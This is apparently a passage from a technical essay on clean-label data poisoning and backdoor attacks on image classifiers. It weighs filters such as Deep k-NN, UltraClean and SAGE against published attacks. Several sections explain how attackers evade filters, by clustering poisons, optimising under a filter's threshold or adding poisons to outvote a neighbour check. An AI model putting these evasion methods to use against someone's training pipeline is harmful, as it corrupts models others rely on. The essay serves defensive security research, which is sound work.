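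These shifts can be compared with the ordinary differences between CIFAR-10 images, whose colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical image is therefore up to $\sqrt{3072}\times 0.25\approx 13.9$ from its class centroid, or roughly 13. Good photographs can fall well to either side of this figure. A low-contrast one whose values typically differ from the centroid's by 0.15 would score 8.3, while a high-contrast one with typical differences of 0.35 would score 19.4.

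A change within 8/255 in ℓ∞ can move the score by at most 1.74, and only if it points directly away from the centroid or directly towards it. An attacker who computes the noise for some other purpose will usually get a direction nearly at right angles to that line. At an exact right angle, a score of 13 becomes

$$\sqrt{13^2+1.74^2}\approx 13.12.$$

Even at 16/255, it rises only to about 13.46. Higher resolution does not help the defender, because the distances between images and the largest possible $\|\delta\|_2$ both grow with the square root of the number of colour values. For a bound of 8/255, the largest shift stays near one eighth of the typical distance ($0.031/0.25$).

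This also guarantees the attacker that no change within 8/255 can push a clean image over a fixed threshold if the image scores more than 1.74 below it. The defender could lower the threshold, but would then also delete clean images with the same scores.

A false label can move a score much further than a bounded perturbation can, without changing the image. Relabelling an image at the centroid of class $-$ as $+$ raises its slab score from 0 to $\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2^2$. If the centroids are 6 apart, the score rises to 36, whereas a change within 8/255 adds at most $6\times 1.74\approx 10.4$. Similarly, an image that a linear model classifies correctly with $y\theta^\top x=2$ has a hinge loss of 0, and flipping its label raises the loss to 3.

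False labels may not stand out in every score. Relabelling shifts the L2 score by at most the distance between the two centroids, which can be small compared with the variation within a class. Zeng and colleagues tested pixel distance by selecting the images closest to each class average and counting how many were clean. On a targeted label-flipping attack, 92% were clean, compared with 83.3% for a random selection. On two clean-label attacks, one of them from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 90% were clean, the same as for random selection, as the limits above suggest. But on Gu and colleagues' backdoor, which uses false labels and a visible trigger, 63% were clean, worse than the 66.7% for random selection, so pixel distance is a poor test for false labels as well.

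### Why a deep network's loss can jump

A deep network's loss can also change by at most a constant times $\|\delta\|_2$, but the constant can be enormous because each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If ten layers each doubled it, the output difference would be 1,024 times the input difference. Random noise mostly misses the directions that a network amplifies, but an attacker can use the network's gradients to find them.

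Turner and colleagues deliberately choose the noise, within the perturbation bound, that maximises a pretrained network's loss on the correct label. The resulting image is still close to the original in pixels, but its loss under that network may be as high as that of an image with a flipped label. Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues expect a clean network to misclassify a poisoned frog, labelled "frog", as the target's class, say "aeroplane". Loss filters are designed to find this kind of disagreement between the label and the network's prediction.

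However, the defender doesn't have the attacker's network. Noise computed on one network often raises the loss on others, but it may not raise it enough for the poisons to stand out. A network that the defender trains on the poisoned data may also fit the poisons, just as it can fit false labels. Shafahi and colleagues observed this when they retrained all the layers of a network with one poisoned frog in the data. Before retraining, the network's activations for the poison matched those for the target aeroplane, and afterwards they were back among those for the other frogs.

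A score based on a poisoned network can even rate poisons as cleaner than clean images. Zeng and colleagues tested a method that reconstructs a typical image for each class from the trained network and treats images close to it as clean. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, every image the method selected was poisoned, because the poisons were closer than the clean images to what the network had learned as typical of the class. The score separated the two groups, but a defender who trusted it would have kept the poisons and deleted the clean images.

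### Invisible changes can still be detectable

People often infer that a filter cannot detect a change that nobody can see. To test this inference, let $P$ be the distribution of clean examples and $Q$ the distribution of poisons. A filter flags some set $A$ of possible examples. Its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$, the share of poisons it flags, and its false-positive rate is $P(A)$, the share of clean examples it flags. Then

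$$Q(A)-P(A)\;\le\;\sup_{B}\,|Q(B)-P(B)|\;=\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If it is 0.1, any filter that flags 5% of clean examples can flag at most 15% of poisons. An attacker who could make this distance small would have a guarantee against every filter that judges examples one at a time. But a defender who looked at many examples together might still notice a small difference that repeats across them.

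A perturbation bound gives no such guarantee. Suppose the attacker makes every colour value in the poisons even. No value has to change by more than 1 out of 255, and the whole change has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.22. The change would be invisible and would hardly move the L2, SVD or k-NN scores. But a program that flags images with only even values would catch every poison and flag almost no natural photographs, because about half of a photograph's 3,072 values are odd. The total variation distance is therefore close to 1, even though the change is far smaller than 8/255.

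The bound instead limits the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that images must move to turn one distribution into the other. When this distance is small, any score that changes slowly with the input has nearly the same average on both distributions. This applies to the pixel-based scores above, but not to a rule like the parity test, whose output can change sharply after a tiny change in the input.

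Real attacks don't leave such an obvious signature, but some are still quite detectable. Han and colleagues compare each training image, in a learned feature space, with a few images that somebody has already verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test with attacks that use no trigger. They discarded less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 1,000 images, so at most about 520 clean images were lost. The true-positive rate was at least 96% and the false-positive rate about 1%, which would put the total variation distance at roughly 0.95 or more.

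That estimate needs correcting if the poisons all belonged to one class, as is usual in such attacks. Flagging the whole class would then catch every poison and only 9% of the clean images, for a difference of 0.91, without detecting any perturbations. It is fairer to compare the poisons with clean images of the same class. Even if all 520 false alarms fell among that class's 4,500 clean images, the difference would be about 0.84. These poisons were hard for people to see but differed greatly from clean images.

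The defender still has to find a rule that separates poisons from clean data. Han and colleagues derive one from verified poisons, which they expect forensic investigators to supply because people can't reliably identify these poisons at a glance. Zeng and colleagues don't need verified poisons. Their method looks for the way of splitting the data in two that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. They argue that existing attacks inevitably shift the data's distribution, and report finding entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. Finding a clean subset is easier than removing every poison, because the subset can be useful even if it contains less than 1% of the dataset.

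Detection also gets easier as the perturbation grows. In *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025), detectors for images of digits stopped missing poisons once the perturbation size reached about 0.2 or 0.3, while the number of false alarms stayed steady. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is more than six times 8/255, so we can't infer much from this result about the smaller perturbations that most clean-label attacks use.

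### What hiding costs the attacker

The tighter the bound, the less room the attacker has to affect the model. Turner and colleagues' backdoor, for example, barely works unless they also make the correctly labelled images harder to classify. They explain in the 2019 version that such images have a large effect on the model because training gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong.

For the aeroplane class they altered 75 images, or 1.5% of the class, and tried three ℓ∞ bounds and three ℓ2 bounds. The larger two bounds in each norm gave more than 70% attack success, where unaltered images with the trigger had given almost none. But the images became less plausible as the bound grew:

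| ℓ∞ bound (out of 255) | ℓ2 bound (pixel scale 0 to 255) | What the images looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 | Plausible, and not substantially different from the originals side by side |
| 16 | 600 | Apparent change of class in rare cases |
| 32 | 1200 | Obvious distortion, and often an apparent change of class |

Turner and colleagues chose an ℓ2 bound of 300 for their main tests. This bound substantially raised the attack's success rate for almost every class once they had poisoned at least 1.5% of that class.

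Making an image harder to classify isn't enough to make it an effective poison. Turner and colleagues found that a little random noise helped the attack, but a lot made it much weaker. They suggest that a very noisy image no longer has any features that compete with the trigger, so the model can fit it while giving the trigger little weight. At test time, the trigger has to outweigh the features of a clear image of another class. Adversarial noise prepares the model for this by adding features of other classes to the training images, so the model must learn to give the trigger more weight than those features. The smoother images from the generative network contain weaker features, which would explain why they made worse poisons.

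The trigger also has to be inconspicuous. Turner and colleagues reduced the black-and-white square to a faint pattern that changed each affected colour value by 32 out of 255. The attack then worked on all ten classes when they poisoned at least 6% of the class, but in their tests of faint triggers on dogs, success was near zero at the two lowest poisoning rates. Random cropping and flipping during training, a standard way to add variety to a dataset, also nearly stopped the attack, but putting the pattern in all four corners restored it. With the ℓ2 bound of 300, the noise and four faint patterns together have an ℓ2 norm of at most about 2.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the poisons would still barely change the L2 score.

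An attacker can also compensate for weaker poisons by using more of them, but this may make the attack easier to detect in other ways. *Pick your Poison* (2023) compares how easily clean-label and dirty-label backdoors are detected by methods that search a trained model for a trigger. At equal effectiveness, the clean-label attacks were slightly easier to detect. On ImageNet they were so weak that the researchers had to repeat the poisons during training to compare them meaningfully. These methods inspect models rather than filter data, but the result means that a clean label can hide a poison from a reviewer and still make the whole attack easier to detect.

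### Feature collision

In a feature collision attack on a pretrained network, the attacker alters a poison so that the network's internal activations for it match those for the target. A small change in pixels can be enough, because the network amplifies some changes. When the developer trains on a poisoned frog with its correct label, the class boundary has to move to put the poison on the frog side, and the target aeroplane often ends up there too.

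Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network whose last layer they retrained to distinguish dogs from fish. They made 1,099 attempts, each with a different test image as the target and one poison in the training data. Every attempt succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack still succeeded every time when they changed each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. However, the set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison.

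A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network. The earlier layers changed until they separated the poison from the target, and the decision boundary hardly moved. They needed about 50 varied poisons, each overlaid with the target image at 30% opacity, to reach 60% success in getting a bird classified as a dog. If two images typically differ by 0.35 per colour value, the overlay alone has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.8, more than three times the maximum that a bound of 8/255 allows. A person may still call the label correct, but the attack no longer fits the tight bound that the filtering argument assumes.

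### How much the test setting matters

High success rates in the original papers can also depend on experimental choices unrelated to filters. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* by reproducing four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changing one condition at a time. Using a more common training algorithm with random crops and flips cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and that of a related attack called convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Every attack weakened at a bound of 8/255. Some of the original poisons were visibly altered, including a "cat" that had become unrecognisable.

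A further comparison tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 under the same perturbation bound of 8/255. The fine-tuning tests used 25 poisons among 2,500 images, and the tests that trained models from scratch used 500 among 50,000. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Reproduction of original set-up | Fine-tuning, white-box | Fine-tuning, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
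| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | not tested | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26 |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Premise 4 therefore holds at this bound for some attacks in some settings. Bullseye Polytope was very effective when the attacker knew the network, but not otherwise. Only Witches' Brew had much success against models trained from scratch, and its 26% is well below the 65% that Hong and colleagues measured at 16/255, although the experiments differed in more than the bound. The backdoor of Turner and colleagues had almost no effect. The benchmark probably weakened this attack by applying the bound to the trigger in the training images as well as the noise, and by using random crops and flips.

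The results also depend on the dataset. With 250 poisons and models trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of attempts and Witches' Brew in 32%. An attack with a low success rate on CIFAR-10 may therefore still work on other datasets.

*MetaPoison*, an attack outside the benchmark, did better against networks trained from scratch. Huang, Geiping and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 plus a small shift in colours, and succeeded 40–90% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Feature collision never succeeded in the same tests. For one network, random crops and flips reduced MetaPoison's success rate from 95% to 76%. When the team made the poisons with one type of network and attacked another, the rate ranged from 26% to 87%. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's commercial AutoML service, which hid both the network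 and the training method, and succeeded more than 15% of the time with as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned. An attacker may be satisfied with those odds, because a failed attempt barely changes the model's ordinary accuracy and gives the developer little reason to look for poisons.

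## Filters that examine a network's internal features

The limits in the previous section apply mainly to scores computed from pixels. Some poisons are much easier to find with scores computed from a trained network's activations. In a feature collision attack, for example, the activations for a poisoned frog match those for the target aeroplane. The poison therefore looks like a mislabelled aeroplane in feature space, and a filter that finds false labels might find it. The attacker can't easily avoid this, because the attack works by moving the poison's features towards the target's.

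The main objection to premise 3 comes from filters that examine a network's internal features. The objection is weaker for attacks that can succeed without moving their poisons into another class's part of feature space.

### Deep k-NN

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the idea into a simple vote among neighbours.

1. Run every training image $x$ through a trained network and record the activations $\phi(x)$ of its penultimate layer.
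2. For each image, find the $k$ other images whose activations are closest to its own in Euclidean distance.
3. Count the labels of those $k$ neighbours.
4. Keep the image if its own label is the most common one or ties for first place. Otherwise, drop it.
5. Train on the images that remain.

The k-NN filter of Koh and colleagues measures how isolated an example is and ignores its label. Deep k-NN instead compares an example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbors, regardless of distance, so it can filter out a poison in the middle of a dense group if the group has a different label.

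The choice of $k$ matters because a poison's neighbours can include other poisons with the same label. Suppose an attacker places five altered ships, all labelled "ship", around a target frog. With $k=3$, a poison's three nearest neighbours might all be other poisons, and the filter would keep it. With $k=11$, at most four neighbours can be poisons, so the filter removes it if the other seven are frogs. In general, $n$ poisons cannot form a majority once $k>2n$. They could still have the most common label if the remaining neighbours came from several classes, but Peri and colleagues found that these neighbourhoods usually contained only two classes.

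The defender doesn't know $n$, so a large $k$ is safer. But if $k$ is much larger than a class, most of even a typical frog's neighbours will be other animals and vehicles, and the filter will start to delete good images. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of one to two times the size of the largest class. Test accuracy fell slightly when $k$ was above that range and sharply when it was more than four times the class size.

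They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, counting only poison sets that had fooled an undefended model. The feature collision test used 16 sets of 50 poisons. The convex polytope test, in which poisons surround the target in feature space, used 102 sets of five poisons in a fine-tuning set of 500 images. They compared the filter with one that removes the images farthest from their class centroid in feature space.

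| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, $k=5000$ | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance to centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, $k=50$ | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | Distance to centroid | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

No attack succeeded after Deep k-NN filtering. The claim that it detects over 99% of clean-label poisons is based on these results, which contradict premise 3 for these two attacks. But the conditions favoured the defender. The networks that supplied the features had trained only on clean images. The feature collision poisons also started with a faint copy of the target laid over them, and the attack penalised large changes instead of capping them. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may work less well against attacks whose poisons don't cluster in this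 way.

### When the vote fails

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested the filter against a stronger attack. Convex polytope stops improving its poisons once they surround the target, which often leaves the target near the edge of the group. Bullseye Polytope instead makes the average of the poisons' activations match the target's, which puts the target near the centre. This makes the attack more likely to work on a network the attacker hasn't seen.

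The fine-tuning set again had 50 images in each of ten classes. The table gives averages over 50 targets and eight networks.

| $k$ | Removed, of 5 poisons | Attack success | Removed, of 10 poisons | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.5% | – | 57.75% |
| 1 | 3.18 | 20.5% | 4.30 | 49.25% |
| 10 | 4.97 | 0% | 6.53 | 26.5% |
| 22 | 4.98 | 0% | 9.91 | 0.25% |

The results fit well with the rule that $k$ must exceed twice the number of poisons. At $k=22$, the filter stopped both versions of the attack but also deleted about 21 clean images, a modest loss in a set of 500. Only a fifth to a third of the deleted images were poisons, and Aghakhani and colleagues regard this low precision as a weakness that future filters should fix.

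A larger $k$ cannot help if the poisons outnumber the target's class. Suppose the class contains $m$ frogs, and $n$ poisoned ships surround the target. When $k$ is large enough for a poison's neighbourhood to include all the other poisons, there are $n-1$ votes for "ship" and at most $m$ for "frog". If $n-1\ge m$, "ship" wins or ties, and the filter keeps the poison in either case. Increasing $k$ further only adds images from other classes, including genuine ships. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter when they outnumbered the target's class.

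The vote also weakens when the target belongs to none of the training classes, as when an attacker wants a picture of a flower classified as a ship. The training set has no correctly labelled flowers to outvote the poisons, and the nearest clean images may be divided among several classes. With flower targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time at $k=50$, a setting that fully stopped it for ordinary CIFAR-10 targets. Stopping it completely required $k>150$, where the filter deleted more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

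Unequal class sizes create a milder version of the first problem. In Peri and colleagues' tests, the filter became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. They copied images in the smaller classes until all classes were the same size, which gave the target's class more votes and made the defence nearly perfect again. This can't help a target that has no class.

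### The retest with 500 poisons

Hong and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, changes of up to 16/255, and $k=500$. They describe this as the best configuration from the original study, but Peri and colleagues recommend a much larger $k$. Their rule based on the number of poisons requires $k>1000$, and their rule based on class size gives 5,000 to 10,000. With $k=500$, a poison's neighbourhood could consist almost entirely of other poisons.

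| | Witches' Brew | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons removed, of 500 | 31 | 431 |
| Clean images removed | 464 | 63 |
| Attack success without the filter | 65% | 100% |
| Attack success with the filter | 3% | 25% |
| Model accuracy without the filter | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Model accuracy with the filter | 86.3% | 93.7% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the filter "fails to remove most poisoning samples". This is true of Witches' Brew, but the filter caught 86% of the Bullseye Polytope poisons and made few mistakes, even with a $k$ that was too small. The 69 poisons it missed were still enough for one attack in four to succeed.

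The difference between the attacks is consistent with the objection to premise 3, because Bullseye Polytope places its poisons around the target in feature space, whereas Witches' Brew matches gradients and doesn't need to put any poison near the target. The filter missed 94% of the 500 Witches' Brew poisons, though it did better than chance, since removing 495 images at random would have caught about five.

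Hong and colleagues don't explain why Witches' Brew succeeded only 3% of the time after filtering. The attack relies on the combined gradient of all its poisons, so losing 31 of 500 should weaken it only slightly. It seems more likely that the two models were trained differently in some other way than that those 31 happened to be the most important poisons. Another difference in training could have hurt both the model and the attack, whereas losing the most important poisons wouldn't explain why accuracy fell by six percentage points when the filter had removed only 1% of the images.

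An unpoisoned model with 86.3% accuracy would choose the attacker's class about 1.5% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Three successes in 100 attempts are hardly distinguishable from that. The attack had apparently stopped working even though 469 poisons were still in the data, so the low success rate is not good evidence that the filter works.

The filter removed 495 images in one test and 494 in the other, which is also odd, because a neighbour vote does not set how many images to remove. The implementation may have capped deletions at about 500, in which case a larger $k$ alone might not have fixed the problem.

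### Comparing whole classes at several depths

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* replaces the neighbour vote with a comparison of class averages and looks at many layers instead of one. It uses a network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations and appear at every depth in many image classifiers. At each such layer $i$, the defender computes the mean $\mu_i(x)$ and variance $\sigma_i^2(x)$ of each channel's activations across the image. The same statistics over all images labelled $y$, written $X_y$, give a centroid for the class. The distance from an image to a class is

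$$d(x,y)=\sum_i \gamma_i\Big[\beta\,c\big(\mu_i(x),\mu_i(X_y)\big)+(1-\beta)\,c\big(\sigma_i^2(x),\sigma_i^2(X_y)\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the cosine distance, $\gamma_i$ is the weight of each layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between means and variances. The filter removes every image that is closer to another class than to the class on its label.

This avoids some of the trouble with counting votes. Imagine all the activations on a line, with clean ships at 0 and frogs at 1. Let a share $\rho$ of the images labelled "ship" be poisons at position $t$. The ship centroid is then at $\rho t$, and a poison is closer to the frogs when

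$$1-t<t-\rho t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad t>\frac{1}{2-\rho}.$$

If poisons are rare, the filter catches those that have moved more than halfway to the frogs. If 70 poisons join 50 clean ships, the threshold rises to about 71% of the way. The poisons outnumber the frogs and would win a large enough vote, but the filter can still remove those past that threshold.

The main experiments used exactly this kind of budget. The attacker could poison 14% of a 500-image fine-tuning set, or about 70 images, and change each colour value by between 10/255 and 30/255. Only attacks that had succeeded without a defence were counted. These are the average success rates after filtering, over four networks:

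| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral signatures | *Have You Poisoned My Data?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.1% | 55.4% | 4.2% |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% | 66.0% | 4.0% |

The new filter barely reduced accuracy, while spectral signatures reduced accuracy from about 90% to 67% or less against the two stronger attacks. EPIC, which removes isolated examples based on their gradients during training, stopped every attack but lowered accuracy to 74% or less. The comparison puts Deep k-NN at a disadvantage, because its vote should fail with 70 poisons against 50 frogs. In another test, with a network pretrained on the related dataset CINIC-10, Deep k-NN generally worked when there were few poisons.

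It may seem surprising that the new filter catches gradient matching, the attack behind Witches' Brew, when Deep k-NN found so few of its poisons in Hong and colleagues' test. The training method may explain this. In these experiments the developer froze the network and trained only a final classifier on its activations. For a linear classifier with weights $W$, predicted probabilities $p$ and a label written as a vector $e_y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

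$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=(p-e_y)\,\phi(x)^\top.$$

The activations $\phi(x)$ are part of the gradient, so an attacker who matches the target's gradient tends to match its activations too. The plots in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* show these poisons almost exactly on top of the target's class. When a model trains from scratch, every layer contributes to the gradient and the activations keep changing, so this link is much weaker.

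The method requires a pretrained network that the attacker hasn't compromised, and it works only for transfer learning. It needs no verified examples from the new training set. The main tests used one pair of classes, ships disguised as frogs, with 30 targets. In the same setting, the poisons that the filter didn't distinguish from clean ships had failed to affect the model, so missing them did little harm.

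### Measuring what denoising changes

Zhao and Lao, in *UltraClean*, look for a different sign of tampering. They assume that a backdoor's poisons contain fine-grained noise and that a network amplifies this noise from layer to layer. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then makes two smoothed copies of each image with standard denoising filters. If $v$ is the model's vector of class probabilities for the original image, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are those for the copies, the image's score is

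$$s=\lVert v-v_1\rVert_1+\lVert v-v_2\rVert_1.$$

The score ranges from 0, when denoising changes nothing, to 4. The defender needs no trusted data, but has to choose what share of the highest-scoring images to delete and then train the network a second time. The method examines the network's outputs rather than its inner layers, but it relies on the inner layers to make small pixel differences visible in those outputs.

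Zhao and Lao tested it on whole datasets against three clean-label backdoors. The first is by Turner and colleagues, the second adds a faint wave pattern to traffic signs, and the third, the hidden-trigger backdoor, makes ordinary-looking images resemble triggered ones in feature space.

| Backdoor and dataset | Data removed | Poisons caught | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.8% | 75.0% |
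| | 20% | 94.7% | 52.9% |
| | 30% | 97.4% | 1.6% |
| Wave pattern, traffic signs | 30% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 1% | 57.3% | 9.2% |
| | 4% | 83.5% | 0% |

Filtering out almost 95% of the 2,000 poisons in Turner and colleagues' backdoor attack left over 100 in place, and the attack was still about half as successful as before. The ImageNet result is more encouraging because the dataset is much larger, with 400 poisons among more than a million images, and model accuracy barely changed. Spectral signatures caught none of the hidden-trigger poisons in eight of ten classes.

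The traffic-sign result is harder to interpret. When the filter removed 30% of the images, it caught only 40% of the poisons, while random deletion would have caught 30%. When it removed 10%, it caught 9.5%, slightly worse than chance. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 52% to 2%, while the model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.5%. As with Witches' Brew in the Deep k-NN retest, an attack can fail even when the filter misses most of its poisons.

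The CIFAR-10 figures come from poisons with an ℓ2 bound of 1200, at which Turner and colleagues had found obvious distortion. Zhao and Lao also tried weaker perturbations, which they describe as an adaptive attack. Lowering the ℓ∞ bound from 32/255 to 8/255 reduced the share of poisons the filter caught from 97% to 76% and raised the attack success rate after filtering from 1% to 23%. Across all the weaker settings, that rate was between 22% and 48%. This gives premise 3 some support, because the perturbations that are hardest for people to see are also harder for this filter to detect.

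### Attackers who know the filter

Reducing the noise is a mild form of adaptation. An attacker who knows which score the defender uses can try to keep that score low while making the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues didn't optimise their attack against Deep k-NN, but they point out that an attacker could add extra poisons close to the existing ones to win the vote. The number needed depends on $k$ and class size. If $k=50$ in a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class, about 25 poisons might be enough. For the full CIFAR-10 dataset with $k=5000$, the attacker would need about 2,500, five times Hong and colleagues' budget.

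Once defenders rely on a particular feature to detect poisons, attackers can add a term to their objective that suppresses it. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for data that combines images and text, considers this the central difficulty in detection. Earlier adaptive attacks have made poisons' activations more like those of clean data, or limited the frequency patterns that some filters look for, without becoming less successful. *TraceGuard* therefore argues that filters should rely on properties that are harder to hide.

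Feature collision has such a property, because the attack only works if the poison approaches the target. But some clean-label backdoors don't need to resemble another class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns that poisons can evade label checks in feature space if they imitate the class on their label. It recommends combining such checks with robust training and inspecting the finished model.

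SAGE, the 2026 filter that compares images with verified examples, keeps those examples secret to make it harder for attackers to adapt. An attacker who has the network can still try to move the poisons towards clean data in general. SAGE's assumption that the verified poisons resemble the rest may be a weaker point. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though each one would then be less effective. They make no claim about attackers who know the reference examples, and they leave tests of these strategies to future work. The high detection rates they report are therefore for attacks that weren't designed to evade SAGE.

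### The need for assumptions

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a general test no attacker could evade is impossible. They show that without structural information about the training data's distribution, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose 200 aeroplane photographs in a dataset have the same small logo in one corner, and no other images do. The photographs may have come from an agency that covers airports, or an attacker may have added the logo. A model could learn to associate the logo with aeroplanes in either case. If the dataset is identical in both cases, any filter that uses only the dataset must give the same result for both, so it will either miss the attack or remove natural images.

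A defender could reasonably remove the logo wherever it came from, because anyone could exploit it and it has nothing to do with being an aeroplane. But wings also help a model recognise aeroplanes, and nobody would want to delete every image with wings. To treat the two differently, the defender needs to know something about aeroplanes that the pixels and labels don't provide.

Khaddaj and colleagues examine the assumptions that existing defences make, often without stating them, and propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Their detection algorithm has theoretical guarantees under a formal version of this assumption, and they report that it also works in practice. An attacker could respond with a weaker trigger, but the model might then rely on it less. The assumption could also fail if a natural feature happened to be stronger than the backdoor.

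The same defense applies to the other filters. Deep k-NN depends on poisons sitting among a larger group of examples with a different label, and UltraClean depends on denoising affecting poisons more than clean images. These assumptions describe particular attacks, so a good result against those attacks doesn't show that the filter will work against a new one. SAGE gets its extra information from poisons that people have verified. This gets around the impossibility argument as long as those examples are representative.

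Dirty-label poisons are easier to filter because the defender can assume that labels should describe what is in the picture. This assumption comes from the task itself, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's method. A bounded clean-label poison satisfies it, so the defender needs a different assumption, which the attacker may be able to violate.

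## Whether unbounded poisoning is really the easier case

An unbounded attacker's options include every bounded clean-label poison, so in the worst case unbounded poisoning can't be easier to stop. Let $A_b$ be the collection of poison sets open to a bounded clean-label attacker, and $A_u$ the larger collection open to an unbounded attacker with the same number of poisons. If $H_d(D_p)$ is the harm that a poison set $D_p$ does when the developer uses defence $d$, then

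$$\max_{D_p\in A_u} H_d(D_p)\;\ge\;\max_{D_p\in A_b} H_d(D_p).$$

The left side is a maximum over more options, so the inequality holds for every defence, including any filter followed by any amount of human review. It assumes that the two attackers have the same access. An attacker who can alter photographs in place can remove the originals, unlike one who can only insert new ones.

The premises therefore contradict each other if they cover every possible attack. A single pass that stopped all unbounded poisoning would also stop Witches' Brew, but under premises 3 and 4, attacks of this kind get through and work.

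One way to defend the claim that unbounded poisoning is easier to filter is to restrict it to attackers who use their extra freedom, by giving poisons false labels or inputs unlike anything in the clean data. Mislabelled images with a shared trigger fit this narrower claim well. A weaker claim is that filtering removes more of an unbounded attacker's options than a bounded attacker's. That is plausible for the pixel-based scores, which small changes barely affect, but the unbounded attacker's remaining options may still be better than the bounded attacker's.

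### Attacks designed around the filter

Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the extra freedom without being caught. They designed attacks to evade their five filters, and 3% poisoned data raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam (with about 124 poisons) and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative.

They ran each filter separately against each attack and judged the attack by the filter that limited it most. The attacker therefore had to evade all five filters without knowing which one the defender would use.

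The attacks work by placing the poisons close together. A detector learns what is normal from the same dataset that contains the poisons, so a group of similar poisons can make its own members look normal. The k-NN filter, for instance, scores an example by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. A single strange email gets a high score, but six identical ones each have five neighbours at distance zero, so they get the lowest possible score however far they are from the other emails.

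Grouping the poisons also helps them get past two of the other filters. The SVD filter is more likely to treat a direction as ordinary variation when many poisons lie along it. The loss filter depends on how well a trained model fits each example, and fitting sixty poisons in one place lowers the training loss more than fitting one stray example, because a change that fits one of the sixty also fits the rest.

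The L2 and slab filters are less sensitive to grouping because a few poisons hardly move the class averages. To evade these filters, Koh and colleagues treat the filter's threshold as a constraint and look for the most harmful points that satisfy it. Their influence attack repeatedly moves each poison in the direction that most increases the test loss. If a step violates the constraint, the attack moves the poison to the nearest point that satisfies it.

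An attacker can put all the poisons of one class in the same place without weakening the attack. For a support vector machine, each badly fitted poison contributes a gradient of $-yx$, so a hundred such poisons with the same label contribute the same total gradient as a hundred copies of their average. If the feasible set is convex, meaning that every point between two permitted points is also permitted, the average will pass the filter too. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one for each class, are enough to reproduce any attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression under these conditions.

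Their other attacks start by finding decoy parameters, which give a high error on the test data but a low loss on the training data. They then search for poisons that lead training to those parameters. The attacks can also require the poisons to have a low loss under the decoy parameters, so that the loss filter is unlikely to remove them.

An older form of the influence attack, with separate poisons and simpler optimisation, never raised the error on Enron above 10%. The improved form raised it to 13% with 1% poisoned data, but had less effect on two image datasets. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 1% to 8%. On MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, 3% had no appreciable effect.

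These results refute premise 2 as a general statement about linear classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about other settings. The attacks are designed to increase overall error, and a developer with a trustworthy holdout set would notice a rise from 3% to 24%. Koh and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, although they report that strong attacks remain possible without the test set. They defend these assumptions by arguing that a secure system should withstand a well-informed attacker.

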